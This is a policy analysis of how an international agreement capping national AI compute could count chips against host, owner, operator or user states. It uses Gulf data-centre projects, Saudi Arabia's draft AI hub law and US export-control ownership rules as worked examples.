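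If two governments each choose one of the four rules, there are 16 possible combinations. With OpenAI as the only user, eight of them count the site once, four count it twice and four miss it. Self-interest is more likely to produce gaps than double counting, because each government would prefer the site to use up the other's allowance. Washington would therefore choose the host or owner rule for this site and Abu Dhabi the operator or user rule, and every such pair leaves the site uncounted.

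The possible counting error grows with the number of countries involved. At Oxagon in Saudi Arabia, the land, chips and customers could belong to three or more countries. If the host, owner, operator and user of the same chips were four separate states, those chips could be counted anywhere from zero to four times.

A shared rule would end the disagreement between the parties, but it would not help if the rule assigned the compute to a state outside the agreement. If the UAE never joined, the host rule would leave the whole site uncounted. (The remedies come up with the older treaties, some of which had the same problem.)

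### What the United States and China would want

None of the four governments most concerned appears to have said which rule it would prefer, so the preferences described here are inferences from the totals and from officials' statements about the sites. The governments have had little reason to state a preference. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September's US-China summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reports.

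If its allowance were tight, the United States would do best under the host rule, because American companies could keep growing abroad on other countries' allowances. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has already said that the Abu Dhabi campus could take on some of the energy burden (Combs, 2026, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*). Under the host rule, the campus could also relieve pressure on the American allowance.

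The allowance in the example would be tight. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, so under the owner rule these five companies would exceed the 10 million allowance on their own. If only running chips counted and installation took six months, their share would be about 8.5 million, which might leave a little room for Abu Dhabi.

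A change of rule would affect many sites besides Stargate UAE. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, representing 48% of the total value. The study uses value as a stand-in for computing capacity. No operator could be identified for 36% of the value, and data collection ended in 2024, before the partners announced the Gulf campuses.

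Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much the operator rule would add to the American total. Epoch AI found that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining quarter, moving from the host rule to the operator rule would add about 12 percentage points to the American share. Richardson and colleagues cite a lower estimate from Synergy Research Group, which puts 54% of computing capacity in the United States. Using that estimate, the increase would be 22 points. Out of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, these increases amount to roughly 2 to 4 million.

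If the US allowance were ample, Washington would have more reason to accept the operator or user rule, because its overseas compute would fit within the allowance and the agreement would give it a basis for supervising that compute. Richardson and colleagues argue that American operators already offer a way to regulate chips that have left the country. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions if enough of the US AI industry depended on sites abroad, which is an argument against leaving supervision to the host.

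American officials have also weakened their own case for the host rule. When the two presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services throughout the region, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. TechRepublic's *In 'Major Milestone,' US and UAE Team Up* reported that the two governments would jointly regulate access to the computing power. A Chinese negotiator could quote both statements as evidence that the site is American. If Trump's November promise to stop American companies from building data centres abroad became law, the host rule would also keep less overseas capacity out of the American total.

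China would want a low total for itself and a high one for the United States, and the operator rule would probably come closest to giving it both. When a Chinese company rents chips abroad from a foreign cloud provider, the compute would count against the provider's country. American-run sites in the Gulf would count against the United States. Chinese companies operated only 5% of the 775 projects by value, although Richardson and colleagues think this is an underestimate.

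The host and owner rules would give China similar totals, because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But the host rule would leave all American capacity abroad out of the American total, and the owner rule would leave out Stargate UAE if G42 holds title. The user rule would count OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi against the United States, but it would also count China's rentals abroad against China. China could accept that if its allowance were far above its present total of about 2 million. If the allowance were close to 2 million, China would probably refuse, unless American export rules had already cut off most of the rentals.

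### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia would want

The UAE would want the operator or user rule as long as it hosts more compute than its allowance. If all five gigawatts had the first gigawatt's ratio of compute to power, they would need an allowance of about 10 million, as much as the example gives the United States.

The owner rule could suit the UAE if its allowance fell between the computing power it owns and the computing power it hosts. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the Trump administration was considering a deal that would set aside a fifth of the UAE's chip imports for G42 and leave the rest to American companies. G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. If that were a fifth of the computing power, the UAE would host the equivalent of 5 to 7.5 million. An allowance of 2 million would then cover everything the country owned but less than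 half of what it hosted. The terms were still under negotiation and could have changed.

If its allowance covered the whole campus, the UAE would lose nothing under the host rule and would gain recognition as a computing power in its own right. Some analysts consider that status very important. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries hosting the new data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) suggests that the Gulf states could become a third global centre of computing, after the United States and China. It also calls their capacity a multiplier for American AI. Both descriptions may be fair, but a system of national allowances that reflected both would count the same chips twice, once for the Gulf states and once for the United States.

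The operator rule may not take as much compute out of the UAE's total as the example suggests. Lutnick described American companies as the operators, but the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a campus that American companies and G42 build and operate together. If G42 counted as a joint operator, part of the campus's compute would still count toward the UAE's total.

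The operator rule would lower Saudi Arabia's total much less, because Humain and DataVolt plan to run more of the capacity themselves. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships differ significantly in how much operational control they give American companies. The user rule would lower the Saudi total more, because 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest Nvidia agreement are for an American client.

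For now the Saudi government could accept almost any rule. In November 2025 the United States cleared Humain to buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). If one GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, that is about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of an allowance the size of the UAE's. The host rule would become a problem only if Humain approached its target of more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. At Abu Dhabi's ratio of H100-equivalents to gigawatts, that would be over 12 million H100-equivalents.

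All these preferences assume that negotiators fix the allowances first. If they based each allowance on the compute a country already had, governments would want a high count on the starting date and a low one afterwards. The UAE would have reason to press for the host rule and for a starting date after Stargate UAE is full. China would have to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips, because leaving them out could lower its starting total by about a third.

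## What happens if compute counts against the host state?

Under the host rule, every AI chip on a state's territory counts against that state's allowance, so even the 50 megawatts that Humain plans for an American client would count against Saudi Arabia's.

The rule's main advantage is that a chip can be in only one place at a time. A verifier who finds one in Abu Dhabi can add it to the Emirati total without reading a purchase contract, a lease or a list of shareholders. This would help in the Gulf, where the host country of all eight projects is known but none has a confirmed chip owner. The host can also act on the count, because it controls the site's entrance and electricity supply.

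Inspectors also have better tools for checking location than for checking customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of checking that buyers comply with US chip export rules. Six establish where chips are, and the other four establish who the customers are or what they do with the chips. The only three methods to get the top rating for effectiveness are all location checks.

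### Foreign workloads on the host's allowance

The host may have little say over what the chips do. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the chips would count against the UAE's allowance, but OpenAI could copy the finished model to servers in Texas and keep using it there. The UAE might not know how large the training run had been.

The host also doesn't fully decide how many chips it gets. The UAE can lower its total by switching chips off, but it needs US permission to raise it. Under the US rule of July 2026, G42 and Core42 can buy advanced chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If they haven't become American companies by then, which the rule doesn't define, they must apply to the Commerce Department.

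The more serious objection is that a rich state could fill its own allowance at home and then use other states' allowances abroad. In the invented example, American companies could fill the American allowance of 10 million H100-equivalents and rent all of the UAE's 1 million, giving them 11 million in total. With ten such hosts they would have 20 million, twice the American limit, and every government would still be complying with the agreement.

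The host rule would work if the agreement aimed to limit the total amount of AI compute, because the allowances would still add up to the same world total. It would work badly if the aim were to keep the United States and China in balance, because it doesn't limit how much compute one country's companies can control. Hosts could refuse foreign tenants or charge them for the share of the allowance they use. An unused allowance would then be worth money, which might appeal to poorer states with cheap electricity.

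### The register

To keep a national total up to date, a verifier would need a list of sites and a running account of the chips in each:

chips at the end of the period = chips at the start + deliveries + transfers in − transfers out − retirements

Every entry needs a serial number, so that the verifier can match a chip leaving one country with the same chip arriving in another.

The starting figure is the hardest to establish, since companies have already installed millions of chips. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies search for these chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. An agreement with national allowances would also need a rule on whether to count small clusters. Their draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A thousand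 clusters of that size would use 1.6% of the UAE's allowance in the example.

Existing US records are a poor substitute for a register, although deliveries look easier to track. Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings show how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many are on a site now. The Commerce Department requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres with a special authorisation. Many chips also pass through distributors and small resellers before they reach a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally including chips that buyers re-export from third countries, but concede that some foreign governments may not cooperate. For the host rule, the registry would need to record each chip's location more than its owner.

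The register would need frequent updates as chips were retired. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. If the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi held about 800,000 chips, each worth 2.5 H100-equivalents, staff there would replace some 3,600 a year at that rate, or about ten a day. Newer chips may fail more or less often. The verifier would need proof that each retired chip no longer worked, because otherwise it could be removed from the register and keep running elsewhere.

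### Location checks

Avellar and Grunewald's six location checks differ in how well they work and in how much access they need.

| Check | How it works | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the records | High | Invasive |
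| Remote video inspection | Watch the site through secure fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, only for setup |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Tell staff with a camera where to go and what to show | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Ask the user to send in a particular chip at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based check | Time a chip's replies to a server at a known location | High | Not invasive |

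A high rating means smugglers, shell companies and well-resourced buyers with links to a state would all find the check hard to evade. The ratings are the two researchers' judgement and do not come from tests.

The delay-based check is the only one that is highly effective without being very intrusive. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. That would be enough to show that a chip is in Riyadh rather than Abu Dhabi. It would not be enough to distinguish a chip in Bahrain from one on the Saudi coast, about 25 kilometres away, so some borders would need several servers or another kind of check.

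Avellar and Grunewald, using estimates from Brass and Aarne, put the cost at under $1 million to develop the chips' software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest annual figure is about a third of what Epoch AI expects one megawatt of Stargate UAE to cost. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version for Blackwell, the generation of chips that Stargate UAE is due to receive.

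Nvidia's version relies on servers that Nvidia runs, and China would probably not accept that in a treaty. In November 2026 Jensen Huang got his job back as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump intervened, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask for the verifier to control the servers.

Randomly requesting the return of a chip tests the same thing without new technology. The user might have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby embassy or consulate, too little time to bring it back from another continent unnoticed. Under a treaty, the chip would have to go to an office of the verifier instead.

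All six checks have weaknesses. People can forge documents and stage what a camera or a visitor sees, and the delay-based check finds nothing while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining them, with continuous delay measurements, occasional video sessions, and visits when a site is high-risk or something looks wrong.

The ratings may also be too generous for a treaty. They are based on a company or a buyer trying to deceive the US government. Under the host rule, the host government itself might want a lower total, and it runs the customs service and may control the telecoms network. Checks on declared sites would also miss an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

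### Unused allowances and counting dates

Companies could exploit the host rule by building in countries with allowance to spare. Saudi Arabia is trying to attract foreign AI companies on a large scale. Its communications minister, Abdullah Al Swaha, said in September 2026 that the kingdom was developing more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity with the private sector, according to Gulf News' *Compute, capital, customers* (2026). At Abu Dhabi's ratio of compute to power, that would be about 28 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. No plausible Saudi allowance would cover that much, so under the host rule companies would look to build much of it elsewhere.

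The companies' home governments could discourage this. The National reports that Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. A tax would make another state's allowance more expensive to use but would not stop companies from using it.

Companies could also build in a state outside the agreement, where their chips would not count against any state. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to every country. They estimate that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would hold only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Under the host rule, such an agreement could fail sooner, because a state outside it could rent land and electricity to American or Chinese developers without having any of its own.

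Scher and colleagues would deny chips to states that had not joined the agreement through export controls, and pressure them with sanctions. The agreement could also forbid its parties' companies from keeping chips in those states. To enforce that ban, however, the verifier would have to know who owned the chips, which the host rule is meant to make unnecessary.

A state could also lower its total through timing. If the count took place every 31 December, a company could send chips abroad in December and bring them back in January, or keep a new shipment in a foreign warehouse until January. Moving a working cluster is slow and costly, so companies would be more likely to hold new shipments in warehouses, and the delay-based check doesn't work during that period. One remedy would be to keep each chip on the sending state's total until the receiving state confirmed its arrival. Random return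 requests around the counting date would also help.

### Data embassies

A host might also accept that the chips are inside its borders but argue that the building is legally foreign. It could cite data embassies, which governments have already created. A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where one country's data is held on another country's territory but stays under the first country's law.

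Estonia signed the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Cyberattacks in 2007 had shown how much the Estonian state depended on its computers, and it now keeps copies of its population, land and business registers in the Luxembourg town of Betzdorf. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law that lets foreign states apply their own law to approved cloud services on its territory. These arrangements mostly protect records and on their own would matter little to a treaty on compute, but Saudi Arabia has proposed something much larger.

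On 14 April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), published a draft Global AI Hub Law for a month of public consultation. The draft mostly concerns whose law applies to data and services in Saudi data centres. It provides for three types of hub.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government, the "guest country" | An approved operator | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
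| Whom it serves | Only the guest country | The operator itself or its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Which foreign law governs | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customer content, the law of an approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| Agreement with Saudi Arabia | A treaty with the guest country | A treaty with the guest country and an agreement with the operator | Approval of the provider and the foreign state; no treaty necessary |
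| Immunity from Saudi authorities | Extensive, similar to an embassy's | Perhaps the same | None |

The private hub comes closest to a real embassy. Its immunities would cover staff, premises, communications, data and the "technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025) explains that Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency such as a fire, and that the kingdom would promise to protect the hub's connections and resources.

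The extended hub would matter most to AI companies. If the United States became a guest country, an American company could run a Saudi data centre under American law for customers around the world. Lawyers disagree about how much immunity the company would have. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reads the rules for private hubs as applying to extended ones unless the parties agree otherwise, while CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording unclear. Outside the hub, the company would normally remain under Saudi law.

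In a virtual hub, foreign law would apply only to what customers store and process. If Nebius set up a Saudi subsidiary and ran its share of Oxagon this way, German law could govern a German customer's data and Korean law a Korean customer's, perhaps on the same chips. Courts in those countries would have "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content, but Saudi authorities could still intervene if they reasonably thought the content might harm the kingdom or another state.

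The Saudi government has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and ComplexDiscovery still described it as a draft in May 2026. There appear to be no later reports of enactment.

Saudi Arabia's draft law has already led people to argue that legally foreign computers can escape a limit on the country they are in. Computer Weekly reported that political analysts and industry insiders expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that US export controls would otherwise have kept out, because foreign systems in the country would have embassy status. The United States dropped those controls before anyone could test this argument.

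### Whether a hub counts as Saudi

If a private or extended hub counted as foreign, the host rule would no longer count compute by location. Saudi Arabia and the United States could take a gigawatt off the Saudi total by signing a treaty, without moving any chips. If each government claimed that the hub was the other's, the gigawatt might not count towards either total.

An agreement could prevent this by counting each chip against the state on whose territory it physically stands, whatever law applies to the building or the data. International law already treats embassies similarly. The host's police may not enter without permission, but the land remains the host's territory.

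The Saudi draft fits this definition well. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), it describes a hub as a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia, or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one. O'Connell notes that a Saudi authority would keep a register of all hubs. The verifier could start from that list. If Saudi Arabia cancelled a virtual hub, the foreign law would continue to apply for at least 120 days, but the chips would count as Saudi before, during and after that period.

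Counting compute against the host state works for virtual hubs, because a Saudi company runs the site and the verifier can count chips without seeing customers' data. It is harder to justify for private hubs. One of the main reasons for counting by host is that the host can admit inspectors, but Saudi Arabia would have given up that power in the hub's treaty, so it would be answerable for chips it could not inspect. It could cancel the treaty to protect its national security, but the hub would keep its privileges for whatever period the treaty set.

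Saudi Arabia could avoid much of this by negotiating a maximum number of chips for each hub and requiring the guest country to admit the verifier. The AI agreement could also forbid parties to grant immunity to any large cluster without such a clause. This would be a modest addition, because the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain already recommend that data-embassy agreements settle access rights and provide for independent audits, according to ComplexDiscovery.

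Military bases would be a harder case. If the US military kept AI chips at Al Dhafra Air Base, a physical definition would count them against the UAE, and neither government would want inspectors inside. An exemption for bases would need a low limit on chips, or the next large data centre might be built on a base. Ships in international waters and satellites are outside any state's territory, so chips there would need a separate rule, perhaps based on where the vessel or spacecraft is registered.

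## What happens if compute counts against the owner's state?

Under the owner rule, a chip counts against its owner's state, wherever the chip is. If Oracle bought half the chips at Stargate UAE, those chips would count against the American limit, just as they would in Texas. An American company could not get round that limit by putting its own chips abroad, as it could under the host rule. But it could still rent chips from a foreign owner, and those would count against the foreign owner's state.

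To apply the rule, a verifier has to find out who owns the chips and then decide which state that owner belongs to. Both steps can be difficult.

### Title, leases and loans

Different parties can own different parts of a data centre. At a hypothetical site near Riyadh, a ministry might own the land, a Saudi developer the building, a French company the solar plant and a Dutch cloud company the chips. The companies' shareholders may live in other countries. If a treaty referred only to "the owner of the data centre", at least three governments could deny that the term applied to them.

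Title to the chips is the natural test of ownership, because the allowance limits chips. A building can't train a model without them, and they can be moved to another building. Whoever holds title can normally sell, move or scrap the chips, and a sale leaves an invoice that a verifier can match to serial numbers.

Leases make ownership less clear. If a bank bought 100,000 chips and leased them to OpenAI for five years, the bank would legally own them, but OpenAI would decide how to use them for most of their useful life. Accountants already treat some leases as purchases, for instance when the customer will own the equipment at the end or use it for most of its working life. A treaty could do the same, so that chips leased for nearly their whole life would count against the customer's state, while chips rented for six months would still count against the bank's.

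A loan secured on chips gives the lender a lien, meaning a right to take them if the borrower doesn't pay. Humain's loan from the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund raises no problem of nationality because the borrower and lender are both Saudi. If the lender were foreign, a default could move tens of thousands of chips from one country's total to another's, even if the chips stayed in the same data centre.

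The distinction between leases and loans matters more in the Gulf because Islamic finance is common there. In an ijara, the bank buys the equipment and leases it to the customer, so the bank holds title even though the deal serves much the same purpose as a loan. Suppose two Saudi companies built identical clusters, the first with an ordinary loan from a New York lender and the second with an ijara from a bank in Bahrain. If the agreement strictly followed title, the first cluster would count against Saudi Arabia and the second against Bahrain.

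### Which state a company belongs to

A treaty could determine a company's nationality by its place of incorporation (where it is registered), headquarters, ultimate parent, majority ownership or actual control. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of parent companies, and its state would determine the nationality. Majority ownership depends on whose citizens, companies or government hold more than half the shares. Actual control depends on who can appoint the board or direct its decisions, whatever their shareholding.

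The joint venture in the table is invented. G42 and Oracle each own half of it, and they have registered it in Abu Dhabi but run it from Texas.

| Test | G42 | Humain | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | UAE | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
| Headquarters | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States |
| Ultimate parent | UAE | Saudi Arabia | No single parent |
| Majority ownership | Probably UAE | Saudi Arabia | No majority |
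| Actual control | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Depends on the partners' contract |

Humain is Saudi on every test. Foreigners may indirectly own a small share of it through Aramco, whose shares trade on the Saudi stock exchange, but far too little to change any result. G42's majority is only probable because the size of each shareholder's stake is unclear. The joint venture is the difficult case because its nationality changes with the test, and three of the five tests give no answer without further rules.

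G42's position could change by April 2027, the US deadline for it to become an American company or apply for approval. If it registered in Delaware to keep buying chips, an incorporation test would count it as American. In the example with 2.02 million H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's count would fall from 202% of its allowance to zero, even though Sheikh Tahnoun would still control the company.

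### Ownership tests in US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, has already had to write tests of this kind. The most precise is in its Affiliates Rule. The bureau keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to buy controlled American goods, and some have got round the lists by forming affiliates under other names, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

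The Affiliates Rule extends the licence requirement to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. Ownership can be direct or through other companies, and the holdings of several listed parties are added together, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains. If one listed company held 30% of a data-centre firm and another held 25%, the licence requirement would apply to the firm. The bureau modelled the test on one the US Treasury has long used for economic sanctions, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

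The rule is not in force. The bureau published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it about six weeks later, after a trade deal with China. Thompson Hine notes that the suspension covers all countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues it through 10 January 2027. The licence requirements will then return unless the bureau acts again. The rule's record is too short to show much about how well a 50% test for chips works in practice, but its place in the trade deal suggests that China would scrutinise any similar test in an AI agreement.

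Negotiators couldn't copy the test unchanged. Export officials only need to know whether a banned owner has a large enough stake, but an agreement with allowances has to assign each chip to one state or divide it between states. The 50-50 joint venture between G42 and Oracle would belong to both partners under a threshold of "50% or more", so its chips would count twice, and to neither under "more than 50%". The treaty would need a tie-breaker, such as the place of incorporation, or would have to split the chips between the partners' states.

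The agreement would also need a method for chains of companies. Suppose an Emirati fund owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the company with the chips. Multiplying the stakes gives the fund 36%, less than a majority, so the chips don't count as Emirati. If only the majority owner at each step matters, the fund controls the holding company, which controls the chip owner, so all the chips count as Emirati. Both methods are reasonable, but they differ most for the layered companies that data centre investors tend to set up.

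Other US rules don't use a percentage. The November 2026 restrictions on overseas data centres apply to customers that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exemption for American companies in the five countries that now need licences similarly includes subsidiaries of a parent headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft would therefore be treated as American for this purpose.

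Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that the bureau appears to include control, as well as share ownership, in the term "ultimate parent". The bureau also expects data centres to check whether anyone in China controls a customer. Including control makes the rule harder to avoid but less predictable, because lawyers can disagree about who controls a company under the same shareholder agreement.

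For the UAE, the bureau names the approved companies. The approval extends to the American firms' subsidiaries, including any in the UAE, and an Emirati private company must petition the bureau to join the list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Emirati government agencies are also approved, but state-owned corporations are not. An agreement with allowances, unlike the bureau, would need to treat those corporations as part of the state that owns them, or a government could lower its own total by moving its chips into a company.

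A list of named owners may be the best of these ideas for a treaty. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so an annex that assigned a few dozen large owners to states would settle where most compute counts without inspectors having to interpret shareholder agreements. The parties would still have to argue about which state to assign G42 to, but they could do so once and openly.

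### What a verifier would have to track

Even with an agreed list of companies, the verifier would need records that go well beyond a chip's location.

| Record | What the verifier needs to know | What could change the count |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Who owns each chip, by serial number | A sale, or a lender taking the chips |
| Leases | Who may use the chips, for how long, and with what right to buy | A new or extended lease |
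| Liens | Which lender could take the chips | A default |
| Shareholders | Who owns the chip owner, up to the last parent | A sale or issue of shares |
| Control | Who appoints the board and who has a veto | A merger or a new agreement among shareholders |

Researchers can already fill in much of the first row from public information, at least with company names. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten count another 1.12 million chips with Chinese owners and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown.

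If only the owner's state matters, the Chinese chips can be counted without knowing which companies own them. About 83% of the world's chips could then in principle be assigned to a country, as long as everyone agrees on the companies' nationality. The other 3.36 million would be more than three times the UAE's allowance in the example, if each chip counts as one H100. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner at all, which is a wide range for a treaty.

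Serial numbers link a title document to a physical chip, but people can fake those too. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, smuggled servers to China and left dummies with copied serial-number stickers in their place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in secret key, which takes longer than checking a sticker but is harder to fake.

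Customer-identity checks are meant to find the people behind a company. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters check high-risk customers more thoroughly than they do now. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration number, its parent companies and subsidiaries, the percentage each shareholder holds and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately profit from the company. Commercial software would then compare these names with US government blacklists and search corporate filings for hidden links. Accredited auditors could later check that the exporter had done this properly.

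These checks can expose a shell company with a restricted parent, but Avellar and Grunewald rate both the checks and the audits as only moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer can hide behind complex structures that the software's database doesn't cover. The task would be harder under a treaty, because a verifier would have to assign every important shareholder to a country, while an exporter only has to look for forbidden ones. If a trust with unnamed beneficiaries held 30% of a company, and Americans and Emiratis each held 35%, the company's nationality could depend on who the beneficiaries were.

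The larger weakness is that an exporter checks the buyer before the sale, when it can still refuse to ship, and has no routine reason to check again. The buyer's shareholders can later sell out to investors from another country while the chips stay in the same racks. Under current US law, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for a distributor's later resale unless they knew the chips were meant for a forbidden destination or purpose. Foreign resellers are liable themselves, but Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through these resellers' records without help from their governments.

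The November rule partly provides for continuing checks. If an overseas data centre starts to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This requirement covers changes in who uses the chips, so a treaty with an owner rule would need a similar one for changes in who owns them. The treaty could require companies to report any sale of chips or change of control within, say, 30 days, and to confirm their shareholders once a year.

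### Gulf stakes in American data centres

The owner rule also applies to Gulf money in the United States. The UAE committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure under the US-UAE AI framework of May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. A commitment to invest doesn't show what the investors will own. They might buy land, buildings or power plants, which wouldn't count under a test based on legal title to chips, or they might buy shares in a company that owns chips.

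Suppose MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, held 20% of a firm with 1 million H100-equivalents in Texas, and American shareholders held the rest. (Both figures are invented, and it is unclear how much American compute MGX has a share in.) If the firm took the nationality of its majority owners, all the chips would count against the United States. If the agreement divided chips in proportion to shareholdings, as some companies do with their greenhouse-gas emissions, 200,000 would count against the UAE. They would use up a fifth of the UAE's allowance in the example, even though the UAE couldn't inspect them or switch them off.

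Proportional counting could put the UAE far over its allowance. If Emirati investors came to own as much compute in America as G42 owned in the Abu Dhabi example, the national total would double to 4.04 million, four times the allowance. The real figure should be lower, because "matching" presumably refers to money, much of which would be spent on things other than chips. Microsoft's stake in G42 would also shift some of the Abu Dhabi chips to the American total.

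Proportional counting is hard to apply to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Their shares change hands every day, and many belong to pension and investment funds with clients in dozens of countries. A treaty would need to count only shareholders with at least a minimum stake, perhaps 10%.

A majority test would create odd incentives. If MGX raised its stake in the Texan firm from 20% to 51%, all 1 million H100-equivalents would count as Emirati and the United States would gain room for another million, even though the chips would still be in the United States and run on American power. Washington might worry about foreign control of AI infrastructure, but it could find the trade attractive if its allowance were tight.

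### Moving ownership on paper

The owner rule is easier to exploit than the host rule, because a company can change the legal owner of its chips in an afternoon, while the chips themselves are heavy and expensive to move.

The easiest way for a firm to move compute out of its state's total is through a holding company. An American firm could register a subsidiary in a country with unused allowance and transfer title to its chips in Texas. If the agreement counts chips against the state where their owner is incorporated, those chips would no longer count toward the American total. Counting them against the ultimate parent company's state would largely prevent this, since the subsidiary still has an American parent. The parent could move its own headquarters abroad, but that is a much bigger step and governments would notice.

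A sale and leaseback is harder to handle. The American firm sells its chips to an independent fund in Bahrain and rents them back for five years. The fund is foreign-owned, so tracing the chips' ownership leads to no American parent, even though the same engineers still run the same models on them.

US officials have already dealt with a similar problem. According to Holland & Knight, they interpret an existing control on chips "for" Chinese companies to cover cases where a Chinese company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. The equivalent in a treaty would be to treat anyone who leases most of a cluster for most of its life as its owner. The American firm's chips would then count towards the US total again.

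But if OpenAI has a long lease on all of Stargate UAE, the same clause would also make OpenAI the owner of that compute. This would move 2.02 million H100-equivalents from the Emirati total to the American one, even if G42 had paid for every chip. The UAE would therefore welcome the clause, and the United States would probably resist it. Treating more leases as ownership would also bring the owner rule closer to counting compute by user.

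Investors can also stay just below an ownership threshold. Under a 50% test, a company might buy 49.9% of a chip owner and acquire the right to appoint its chief executive. Several companies from one country might also buy 17% each. The Affiliates Rule's method of adding up holdings would cover the group if the treaty added them up by nationality, but it would not cover a single investor who controls the chip owner through a contract. Only a control test would cover that investor, and the verifier would need to read the contract.

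Options are another way to separate ownership from its benefits. A foreign fund might in effect just store chips for an American firm that had the right to buy them for one dollar whenever its government's allowance went up. The treaty could count such an option as if the firm had already used it. It shouldn't count every option this way, because a right to buy at market price in four years may never lead to a sale, and two companies might hold options on the same chips. The treaty would have to distinguish between options by their price and timing.

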